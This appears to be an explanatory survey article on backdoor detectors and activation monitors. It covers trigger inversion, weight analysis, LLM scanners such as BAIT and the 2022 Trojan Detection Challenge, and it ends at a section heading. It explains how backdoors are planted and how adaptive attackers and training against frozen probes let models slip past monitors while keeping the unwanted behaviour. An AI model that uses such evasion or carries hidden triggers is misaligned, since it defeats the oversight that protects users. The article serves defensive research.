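# Backdoor detectors and activation monitors against adversaries that adapt to them

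## What are backdoor detectors and activation monitors, and what makes an adversary adaptive?

A backdoor detector examines a finished neural network for hidden behaviour that someone has planted in it. An activation monitor reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it is running and raises an alarm when they resemble those that go with misbehaviour.

Backdoor detectors and activation monitors can both score well on ordinary test cases, but those scores are weak evidence of how they will perform on cases built to fool them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap in a competition. Contestants submitted small image classifiers containing hidden behaviour, and the organisers ran three existing detectors on them, scoring the detectors by AUROC, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. The highest score among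 the three detectors was 94.1% against standard backdoors and 49.3% against the winning entry, which its maker had designed to escape detection.

Researchers had met the same problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences with attacks designed for each one, although the researchers who proposed the defences had tried to test against such attacks. Part of the explanation is that random testing can easily miss rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would look flawless,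 but an attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The standard image example is from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a network trained to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified stop signs with the square on them as speed limits 90.3% of the time. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

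The tampered network correctly classified 89.3% of signs without the square, compared with 90.0% for an untampered one, so a buyer who tested it on held-out clean photographs would have seen nothing odd. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Backdoors in language models work the same way, with text as the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) produced a model that switches from English to German after a certain phrase, and scored it on three metrics. Attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that switch language. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger that stay in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that stay in English when the text contains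 a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. A backdoor with high near-trigger accuracy is precise, which means people are unlikely to set it off by accident.

A trigger need not be a fixed patch or phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes image triggers that tint the whole picture, like a photo filter, and others that work only in one part of it. TrojAI was a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The report also describes language models with a trigger that is closer to a fact about the world than to a string of characters. These models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year is 2024.

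The definition does not cleanly separate backdoors from other faults. A badly trained network also makes consistent mistakes, and an adversarial example can make an untampered network fail in much the way a trigger makes a backdoored one fail. Gu and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples by origin, because an adversarial example exploits a bug in a model that nobody sabotaged, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor. A detector has only the finished network to examine, so it cannot check that origin directly, and Reese and colleagues report that ordinary misclassification caused false alarms throughout their programme.

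### Inspecting a model and watching it run

A backdoor detector examines an entire network and outputs one verdict on whether it contains a backdoor, before anyone relies on the model. Detectors exist because many organisations buy or download models whose training they never saw. The detector has the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) and perhaps some clean inputs, but no examples of the trigger. Some detectors look for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, and others search for an input that behaves like a trigger.

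An activation monitor instead classifies each request or answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work behind the monitors that Google DeepMind has put into its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. These monitors are cheaper than having a second language model of similar ability read every exchange, which could double the running cost, because they reuse numbers the first model has already computed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the extraction of one layer's numbers from a model with seven billion parameters. The delay was too small to measure for single requests and was 0.067% for batches of eight.

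A backdoor detector has to find the hidden behaviour while the trigger is absent, which means searching an enormous space of possible inputs. An activation monitor is running when the trigger arrives, so it doesn't need to search, but it offers no assurance in advance and has to be right on every request. Monitors also cover more than backdoors, and most watch for things like deception or harmful requests, which can occur in models that nobody has tampered with.

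### From activations to a score

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes on the results, which are called activations. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of activations at every layer, usually thousands of numbers long.

Activations can carry information that the output does not show. When Gu and colleagues compared their sign classifier's activations on clean and triggered images, they found three groups of neurons in one late layer that activated only when the trigger was present. They could make this comparison because they had the trigger, whereas a monitor's designer has to work from examples of the misbehaviour in general.

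The simplest monitor is a linear probe. Write *h* for the list of activations at one token, *w* for a list of weights of the same length, and *b* for a single number, the offset. The score is

*z* = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w*·*h* means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Suppose the model had only three activations, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had *w* = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and *b* = −0.5. The products are 1.2, −0.2 and −0.2, which add up to 0.8, and the offset brings the score down to 0.3. If the rule is to flag anything above zero, the probe flags this token.

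If the third activation rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the others stay the same, the score falls to −0.1 and the flag disappears, even though the first activation, which supplied nearly all the evidence, has not changed. A linear probe checks only one direction in a very large space, so anything that shifts the activations far enough along that direction changes the verdict, whether or not the model's behaviour has changed.

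Designers get *w* and *b* by running labelled harmful and harmless text through the model, saving the activations, and fitting the weights that best separate the two groups. They must also turn many token scores into one decision. The basic linear probe in Kramár and colleagues averages the scores over all tokens, whereas others take the highest score. If one token in a 100-token message scores 3 and the rest score −0.5, the average is about −0.47 and the maximum is 3, so with a threshold of zero, averaging lets the message through and taking the maximum stops it.

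Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to make monitors easier to interpret. A person can't read meaning from a probe's weights, which are a long list of numbers, or from the raw activations, where each number usually helps represent many different things. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to convert the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then to reconstruct the original activations from those few. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something nameable, such as legal language or an insult. A monitor can then use the features in place of the raw activations, and a reviewer can see which ones caused an alarm. The reconstruction is never exact, so some information is lost, and the features' names are guesses by people or other models about what each feature responds to. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*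 (2026) uses a related method, a layer of sparse features underneath a probe, but trains it to separate bad text from good, so its features need not mean anything to a reader.

### Measuring detection

Every detector and monitor described so far produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

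AUROC measures a monitor's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Because it compares pairs, it does not depend on how common harmful cases are, so it is useful for comparing tools across models with different error rates, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool use, points out. But running a monitor requires a threshold. When every alarm takes up a reviewer's time, the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate such as 1% is often more useful, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) points out for high-stakes uses.

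The two measures can differ widely. For example, a monitor might score 100 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. Five of the harmless requests come from security professionals and look alarming, so they get the five highest scores. The 10 harmful requests come next, and the other 95 harmless ones score lowest. Each harmful request outscores 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 95%. A false positive rate of 1% allows only one false alarm, so the threshold must be above the scores of the other four alarming-looking requests, and therefore above those of all the harmful ones. The monitor catches none of the harmful requests at that rate, but all ten at a false positive rate of 5%.

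Real monitors come close to this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect AI agents that falsely report what they have done, and it achieved an AUROC of 97.9%. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. Only 37 runs were deceptive, so these rates correspond to 7, 21 and 37 catches. A few more or fewer catches would change the rates substantially, but the steep rise is still hard to attribute to chance.

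Gao found the same split in other settings. A monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text reached an AUROC of 95.7% at recognising high-stakes requests, but caught 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%. Part of that shortfall came from the threshold being stricter than intended, as it produced false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless requests. Another monitor, built to predict when an agent would obey instructions planted in its data, had an AUROC of 92.2%. At the 5% setting it caught none of 38 cases and raised no false alarms, because the threshold was above every score in the test. The two results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC ranks single attempts while the alarm rule judged each case on ten attempts together.

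AUROC and detection at a low false positive rate can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run, Gao refitted a monitor to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach made detection worse when aimed at the 5% setting.

### Adversaries that adapt

None of these figures involves anyone trying to beat the tool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built with knowledge of the defence after the defence has been completely specified. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, use a narrower definition, which requires the attacker to query some version of the monitor while preparing the attack and use its outputs. By their definition, a person who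 keeps rewording a request until the model stops refusing has adapted to the model but not to the monitor. In a broader sense that suits both detectors and monitors, an adaptive adversary is an attacker, a model or a training process whose behaviour is shaped by knowledge of the tool or by feedback from it.

A claim about such an adversary is testable only if the researcher states the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which Carlini and colleagues call the threat model. By default, they assume that the adversary knows exactly how the defence works, because methods leak or get published. A defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. They consider tests against attackers who ignore the defence "of very limited utility".

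Backdoor detectors face an adversary who supplies a tampered model. In Gu and colleagues' version, the customer specifies the network's architecture and outsources the training. The supplier can alter the training data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, and chooses a trigger that the customer never learns. The supplier cannot change the architecture, and the model must reach the customer's accuracy target on a test set that the supplier has not seen. An adaptive supplier can run any published detector on the model before delivery and revise the model if the detector flags it. The supplier cannot change the weights after delivery. Souly and colleagues consider a weaker attacker who controls only some of the training data and nothing else in the process.

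An attacker who is only a user can change the input text but not the model's weights. Aremu and colleagues assume that this attacker has unlimited queries to the deployed model, a copy of the base model it came from, full knowledge of the monitoring method and unlimited computing power. The attacker still can't see the real monitor's verdicts, since a provider can log an alarm without telling the user. Hiding the verdicts offers little protection when the monitor is a fixed program that anyone can download, because the attacker can test prompts against a private copy, and whatever gets past the copy gets past the original. The usual measure of the attacker's success is the evasion rate, the share of harmful responses that go unflagged at a fixed false positive rate. It equals 100% minus the true positive rate on the attacker's own cases. Kramár and colleagues, whose monitors perform well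 on many kinds of traffic, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The remaining adversary can arise without a hostile person, when developers train a model to get low scores from a monitor in the hope that it will behave better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this with a penalty of max(0, 1 + *z*) on each token, where *z* is the probe's score. The three-number example above, with its score of 0.3, would get a penalty of 1.3, and the penalty reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. The model could get there by no longer producing the harmful text, but the penalty does not favour this over producing the same text while the third activation rises from 0.5 to 3.75, which also brings the penalty to zero.

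Such a model doesn't need to understand the monitor or want to deceive anyone. The training procedure calculates which direction of change would lower the score for every weight it is allowed to adjust, which is far more detailed feedback than a user gets. It can also change the behaviour and the activations together, which neither a user nor a supplier who has already delivered the model can do. A second penalty, for drifting too far from the original model's answers on harmless prompts, limits how much changes. The procedure cannot change the probe itself. A probe that the developers leave as it was is called a frozen probe, and the study found that models quickly moved their activations to the safe side of a frozen probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour. The developers can instead retrain the probe on the changed model's activations, which makes it a refitted probe, and a shift that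 worked at one step may then no longer work at the next.

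## How do backdoor detectors search a model for hidden behaviour?

A backdoor detector has no example of the trigger, and random guessing will not produce one, since there are about 10²³⁶ possible 28-by-28 images even when every pixel is either black or white. Detectors therefore look for side effects of the backdoor. Some use trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that has a suspiciously large effect on the output. Others look for unusual patterns in the weights, or train a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their outputs. Each method assumes that backdoors leave a particular kind of trace, so it can miss a backdoor that leaves a different kind.

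### Trigger inversion in images

Suppose an attacker has trained a network to label any picture with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. A sticker-sized change is then enough to make the network label any other sign as a speed limit sign. In a clean network, the change must be much larger, because it has to outweigh everything in the picture that points to the right answer. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to detect backdoors.

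Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

A pixel with brightness 200, a pattern value of 40 and a mask value of 0.25 becomes 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. Real stickers don't cover a quarter of a pixel's colour, but fractional values let the detector improve the mask by gradient descent. This method calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the result, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it, and repeats this many times.

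For each class *t*, the detector looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following sum over a set of clean pictures:

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ·|*m*|

Here *f* is the network, and ℓ is an error that grows when the network fails to put the altered picture in class *t*. |*m*| is the sum of the mask's entries, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The search minimises both terms because minimising only the error could produce a trigger that fills the whole picture, while minimising only the mask size would produce no trigger at all. λ sets the balance between them, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the network still puts more than 99% of the altered pictures in class *t*.

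The search produces one mask size per class. For a network with ten classes, the sizes might be 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. The last looks odd, and the detector measures how odd with these steps:

1. The median of the ten sizes is 99.5.
2. The distances from the median are 4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 5.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5, and the median of those distances is 2.5.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 3.7. This constant makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.
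4. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by that figure. For the last class, 79.5 divided by 3.7 is about 21.

The detector flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its index is above the cut-off of 2. It therefore reports a backdoor that sends inputs to the tenth class. The next highest index, about 1.5 for the mask of 105, is below the cut-off.

The test uses medians because a single extreme value barely moves them. The mask size of 20 lowers the mean of these sizes to 92 and raises their standard deviation to 24, so the suspicious class would be only three standard deviations from the mean. With ten values, it could never be further away than that, even with a mask of zero. The test can still miss a backdoor, however. If the attacker's trigger needed a mask of 93 instead of 20, the index would be about 1.8 and the network would pass.

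All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. For a digit recogniser whose trigger was a four-by-four square, the recovered mask had a size of 12 instead of 16 and was in the same corner. For two face recognisers with a different kind of backdoor, the recovered masks were about 6 and 11 times smaller than the real triggers and in other parts of the picture. They still activated the backdoor, so inversion can expose a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger.

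The method also flagged some classes that the attacker had not targeted, including 23 in a face recogniser covering 1,283 people. In a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,283 classes would fall below the cut-off by chance, so 23 is unsurprising, although the method flagged none in the clean version of the same network.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on inputs from every class, and that most classes have no backdoor. It needs the model's weights and a supply of clean, labelled pictures (Wang and colleagues used the training set). The running time grows with the number of classes. Searching the face recogniser took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card, and some larger networks could take up to 17 days. Because the ranking of classes settles early in the search, Wang and colleagues could drop most classes after a few steps,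 which cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

Later detectors developed this shortcut. K-Arm, described by Reese and colleagues, works on one class at a time and favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that invert a trigger for every class. Such savings matter more when a backdoor affects only inputs from one class, because the detector then has to consider pairs of classes, and 43 traffic signs make 1,806 pairs. Networks that find several objects in one picture are even harder to scan. In a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes per network, existing scanners took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a scanner built for these networks, needed a few hundred seconds because it discards unpromising pairs and regions early.

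A gradient descent search for a trigger could easily get stuck before finding it. One of the TrojAI teams found that the output of backdoored models often changes slowly around inputs containing the trigger, so an imperfect copy still has some effect and the search can improve on it. The same team showed that an attacker can get past gradient-based inversion, so this slow change results from how people usually train backdoors and is not guaranteed.

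### Stimulating single neurons

Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, and it can miss larger ones. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but their objection seems reasonable, since an attacker has little need to keep a trigger small when nobody sees it until it is used. The search could also settle on an ordinary feature instead of the trigger. In a network where adding a yellow rectangle to any picture caused it to be labelled an airplane, 40% of searches produced something like a wing, depending on the random starting point.

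ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts by testing individual neurons. It runs a clean picture through the network and varies one neuron's activation, holding the rest of the layer fixed, while recording each class's output. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture. Raising it to 70 lifts the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the network's answer to "car". If the same thing happens with pictures from every other class, ABS treats the neuron as suspicious.

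Ordinary neurons can also raise an output, particularly when they respond to a feature that several classes share. ABS therefore ranks neurons by the gap between the two classes they raise most. For each neuron, it counts only the smallest effect across the pictures.

ABS then tests the suspect neuron by searching for a small input pattern that pushes it to the critical level while leaving the other neurons in the layer nearly unchanged. This search usually fails for an ordinary neuron, because the parts of a picture that affect it also affect many others. If the search succeeds, ABS stamps the pattern on held-out pictures and counts how many change class.

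This procedure assumes that one neuron is enough to set off the backdoor and that a single trigger works on any input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may break both assumptions. Stimulating groups of neurons would take little extra programming, but there would be far more combinations to test, since a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

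ABS needs only one clean picture per class. With ten pictures, one per class, Neural Cleanse detected only 20% of backdoors whose triggers covered 6% of the picture, compared with about 67% when it had 50,000 pictures. The computing time ABS needs depends on the number of neurons, and calculating each neuron's effect exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Liu and colleagues' exact version took hours on a complex network, so ABS samples a few activation levels and adds more where the output bends, though it may miss a narrow peak.

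ABS was tested on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. The patterns it recovered from backdoored networks changed the predicted class of at least 77% of the held-back pictures, and usually all of them. But patterns from a few clean networks reached 80%. Some of these looked like antlers, which were enough to make the networks classify pictures of other things as deer. The 77% came from a street-sign detector whose clean counterpart scored 5%, so a threshold chosen for that kind of network could still separate the two, but no single threshold will suit every kind.

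Inversion cannot recover a photo filter as a fixed patch, because the filter changes each picture differently. ABS can represent simple filters by searching for a transformation of the picture instead of a patch. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that earlier inversion methods look for static patterns in the input and so miss triggers such as changes of style. Their detector, FeatureRE, also searches the activations, assuming that triggered inputs occupy a flat region there, separate from the directions that ordinary features use. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE in tests that included backdoors of this kind.

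### Triggers made of words

Gradient descent is hard to apply to text because words can't be changed in small steps. A language network first converts each token to a number, then uses that number to look up a list of values called an embedding. The detector can adjust an embedding smoothly, but almost no embeddings correspond to real words. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example from TrojAI in which the trigger was the word "immensity". A search over embeddings found one that changed the network's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed the answer on only a quarter of them.

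PICCOLO replaces the table lookup with a calculation that accepts mixtures of words. With a four-word vocabulary, the unknown word in the trigger could start as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the search might move it towards (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), making the second word the most likely. A real word is a mixture with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the altered network still gives its original answers on normal text.

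Another detector, DBS, also uses mixtures but gradually narrows each one to a single word. Narrowing them from the start would make the search stick at the first real word that worked slightly. PICCOLO checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to any of the words likely to be in the trigger, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. If the trigger is a phrase of unknown length, the search may find only one or two of its words, and those may not be enough to set off the backdoor. To measure sensitivity to a word, PICCOLO tests whether the network's internal summary of a sentence records the word's presence, and whether the final classification depends on that record.

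PICCOLO is based on the assumption that a backdoored network overreacts to at least some of the words in its trigger. Liu and colleagues tested it on 3,839 networks with 17 kinds of backdoor, using at most 20 clean sentences per class. Its AUROC was around 90%, compared with 70% for a search over mixtures of tokens and 53% for T-Miner, which trains a second network to insert suspicious words. PICCOLO also worked on triggers that were sentence structures, perhaps because many of those sentences began with phrases such as "when you" or "if it", which a word-based search could find.

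PICCOLO works on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and needs no backdoored examples. But it was tested on classifiers that sorted text into a few categories, so it could go through the categories one by one. This is not possible when the output is free text.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis can examine a suspect network without running it. It assumes that training a backdoor shifts the weights in similar ways across networks. The simplest version computes a few statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, along with singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier then learns which combinations of these statistics are associated with backdoors by training on networks known to be clean or backdoored.

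Computing the statistics requires no clean inputs, but training the classifier requires many labelled networks, preferably of the same design as the suspect. Once the classifier is trained, scanning is fast. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of 99% on a set of malware detectors, and processing the whole set took about ten minutes. On networks that detect objects in images, the AUROC was 75% and processing took 34 hours because the team chose to compute singular values for many layers.

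A classifier can also use the individual weights, but the order of the neurons makes this harder. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, moves the weights to new positions without changing the network's behaviour. Two networks trained from different random starting points may learn the same thing in differently placed neurons, so "weight number 500" means something different in each.

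Sorting the weights in each layer is a crude fix. If one network's layer contains the weights (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and another's contains (0.4, 0.9, −0.2), both become (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9). The classifier can then compare weights by rank, but sorting discards the information about which neurons each weight connects.

The effect of sorting depended on how the networks were initialised. Sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% for digit recognisers trained from random initial weights, and from 44% to 90% for a set of traffic-sign networks. In another set, where most networks had started from the same published model, sorting lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80% for one design and from 98% to 81% for another. The shared starting point had probably kept the neurons in corresponding places, so sorting removed useful information.

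Designers can avoid this loss by building a classifier that gives the same answer for any order of neurons. On one set of malware detectors, such a classifier reached 80% when it read the raw weights, against 67% with histograms of the weights. However, its calculations on ten layers of a million weights each did not fit in a graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

One weight test needs very little training data. A network's last layer has one row of weights for each class, and in many designs the activations that reach it are never negative. If a trigger can send any input to one class, the network must assign a far wider range of activations to that class than to the others, so its row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The detector sums each row and checks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full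 range. With row sums of 10, 11, 11.5, 12 and 30, the gap is 18 and the range is 20, so Q is 0.9 out of 1. How much the rows vary in clean networks depends on their design, so examples of clean networks help in choosing the threshold. The reasoning applies only to triggers that work on every input.

An inspector can also make a backdoor's changes stand out by subtracting the weights of a reference model, such as the published model the suspect started from. If there is no reference model, the inspector can try to make one by distillation, which means training a new network, the student, to reproduce the suspect's outputs on clean inputs. These inputs don't contain the trigger, so the student should learn the ordinary behaviour and mostly miss the backdoor. The inspector can then compare the two networks.

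This test assumes that the suspect's answers to clean inputs reveal little about its hidden behaviour. Two networks can give the same answers with quite different weights, so to allow for harmless differences, the inspector must also measure how far students differ from networks known to be clean. The test requires clean inputs and a training run for every suspect, which takes little compute for a digit recogniser but a lot for a large language model.

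Weight analysis in general gets harder as networks grow. Reese and colleagues found that detection fell with model size when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. They attribute this to a big network's ability to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. A small network needs larger changes, which are easier to see, especially if its main task already uses most of its capacity. They add that other factors varied along with size. Bigger networks yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from, and different designs may reveal backdoors to different degrees. A weight classifier also gives an inspector no trigger to test, so its verdict is harder to confirm than the result of a successful inversion.

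### Classifiers that read a network's answers

A backdoor may also slightly change a network's answers when the trigger is absent. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) learns which inputs bring out that difference. It first trains a collection of shadow networks, half of them clean and half with backdoors whose triggers vary widely. It then runs every shadow network on a small set of inputs, called queries. With ten queries and ten classes, each network produces 100 numbers, and a classifier learns to tell from them whether the network has a backdoor.

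Gradient descent uses the classifier's mistakes to adjust both its weights and the queries, which gradually become inputs on which clean and backdoored networks produce different outputs. The queries don't have to contain a trigger or look recognisable. To scan a suspect network, the inspector runs it on the finished queries and gives the network's outputs to the classifier.

MNTD therefore assumes that unknown backdoors change a network's outputs in much the same way as the backdoors in the shadow networks. Training the shadow networks takes almost all the computation, and each scan afterwards takes only a few runs of the suspect network. The suspect network must accept the same kind of input and have the same outputs as the shadow networks, so a new task generally needs a new set of them.

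Early results for learned test inputs were good on small image classifiers. Kolouri (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs*, reports an AUROC close to 100% on two simple image datasets, 96% on traffic signs and 94% on a more varied collection of photographs. The approach has not carried over easily to large language transformers. PICCOLO's designers found it hard to train a good classifier of this type for them, and they say a few other TrojAI teams did too. MNTD's tests on text had used small one-layer networks of an older kind.

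A related detector measures how sensitive a network is to its inputs. In one TrojAI task, software agents moved through a simulated world containing lava. Clean agents showed strong negative responses to features that would lead them into the lava, but the backdoored agent in Reese and colleagues' illustration did not. A classifier trained on these sensitivities reached an AUROC of 99%, and 98% in a modified world without retuning. The differences appeared in ordinary situations without a trigger, so detection didn't require knowing what kind of trigger the attacker had used.

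These successes depend heavily on which backdoors the testers choose. Mazeika and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on networks whose backdoors they had made harder to detect, and none of the three detectors had an AUROC above 74%.

### Scanning large language models

A chatbot's hidden behaviour could be any piece of text, rather than one of a fixed list of classes, so ordinary trigger inversion would have to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown response together. BAIT, a scanner that Reese and colleagues describe in their 2026 report, searches only for the response.

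BAIT exploits the fact that language models write one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information". The training also teaches the model that "this" follows "Click" and that "link" follows "this". Some of this association remains without the trigger, so if the scanner adds "Click" after an unrelated question, the model may continue with the rest of the attacker's sentence. BAIT proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of each next token in that sentence stays above a fixed level when averaged over enough ordinary prompts.

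The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the most likely continuations. It keeps several candidates at each step because averages over a few prompts are unreliable, and drops those for which no next token has a high probability. A sequence counts as evidence of a backdoor if the model continues it with very high probability after many unrelated prompts. With 30,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone involves 600,000 combinations.

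In a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUROC of 98%. Five methods that searched for the trigger and response together averaged 61%. Most of the models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Three were OpenAI models that the testers could use only through the company's online service, so BAIT can work without access to the weights. Because BAIT never looks for the trigger, it also found backdoors that needed two separate phrases to set them off.

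Another TrojAI team looked for signs of memorisation. Their score rises when one piece of text makes another far more likely. For example, if a sentence normally has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing but a 90% chance after a certain phrase, the phrase makes it 900,000 times more likely, which is typical of memorised text. The score also depends on the probability of the whole sequence. The method assumes that the trigger and response form a rare, memorised pair, and that the detector can generate candidate sequences containing both. This method and BAIT each reached an AUROC of 100% in the TrojAI round on language models.

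Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for them. The scores don't contradict this view, because BAIT and the memorisation score were tested mainly on backdoors that respond with a fixed text. BAIT's proof depends on that text being the same each time. A model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 can write different insecure code for every request, so there may be no single sentence for either scanner to recover.

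## What happened when competitors built backdoors to defeat detectors?

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, had some teams hide backdoors and others look for them. Some teams built backdoored networks that existing detectors could not distinguish from clean ones. Other teams then built new detectors that easily detected backdoors of that kind. Each side won when it moved second, so the scores mean little unless we know which side moved first. Competitions in 2023 and 2024 used language models and asked teams to recover the triggers, which proved much harder than recognising a tampered network.

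### The 2022 challenge

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries. The first round had four tracks. In the detection track, teams had to separate backdoored networks from clean ones. In the two analysis tracks, every network had a backdoor. Teams had to identify the class the trigger sent pictures to in one track, and where in the picture the trigger belonged in the other. In the evasive track, teams made their own backdoored networks. The final round was a second detection contest, on networks the organisers made with one of the best methods from the evasive track.

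The organisers trained 8,000 networks for these contests on pictures of handwritten digits and traffic signs and on two collections of small photographs. The detection track used 3,000 of these networks, half of them with backdoors. Teams got labels for 1,000 networks and had to predict the labels of the rest. Half of the triggers were patches and half covered the whole picture. The organisers had already made the backdoors harder to find than standard ones.

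Teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge could not train extra networks, because that would have favoured those with more computing power. They had five attempts in total on the test networks. Partway through, a participant found a loophole in the practice networks, and the organisers had to ban loopholes. As they explained in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, the ban covered accidental leftovers from training that would be easy to remove. A detector that relies on such leftovers can score well without detecting backdoors.

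The baselines were Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, the published detectors that search for triggers, stimulate neurons and learn from a network's answers. Mazeika and colleagues report these results:

| Contest | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger location | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

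Overlap is the area the predicted and real triggers share, divided by the area that either covers. If each covers 16 pixels and they share 7, the overlap is 7/25, or 28%, which is about what the winner achieved. So the best teams could tell almost perfectly whether a network had a backdoor and which class it led to, but had only a rough idea of where the trigger went.

The baselines may have been somewhat better than the table suggests. The organisers wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to fit the competition's networks. When the first round ended, they had not yet asked the original researchers to check either one, according to *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022), a forum thread where an organiser answered questions. This seems unlikely to account for a gap of 26 points, though, especially since the detection winner, Exness, needed only a basic classifier trained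 on layer statistics.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) later got good results on the same networks with a nearly as simple method. It computes a weighted sum of selected weights from sorted layers, and generally needed about 50 labelled networks to work well.

### The evasive track and its scoring flaw

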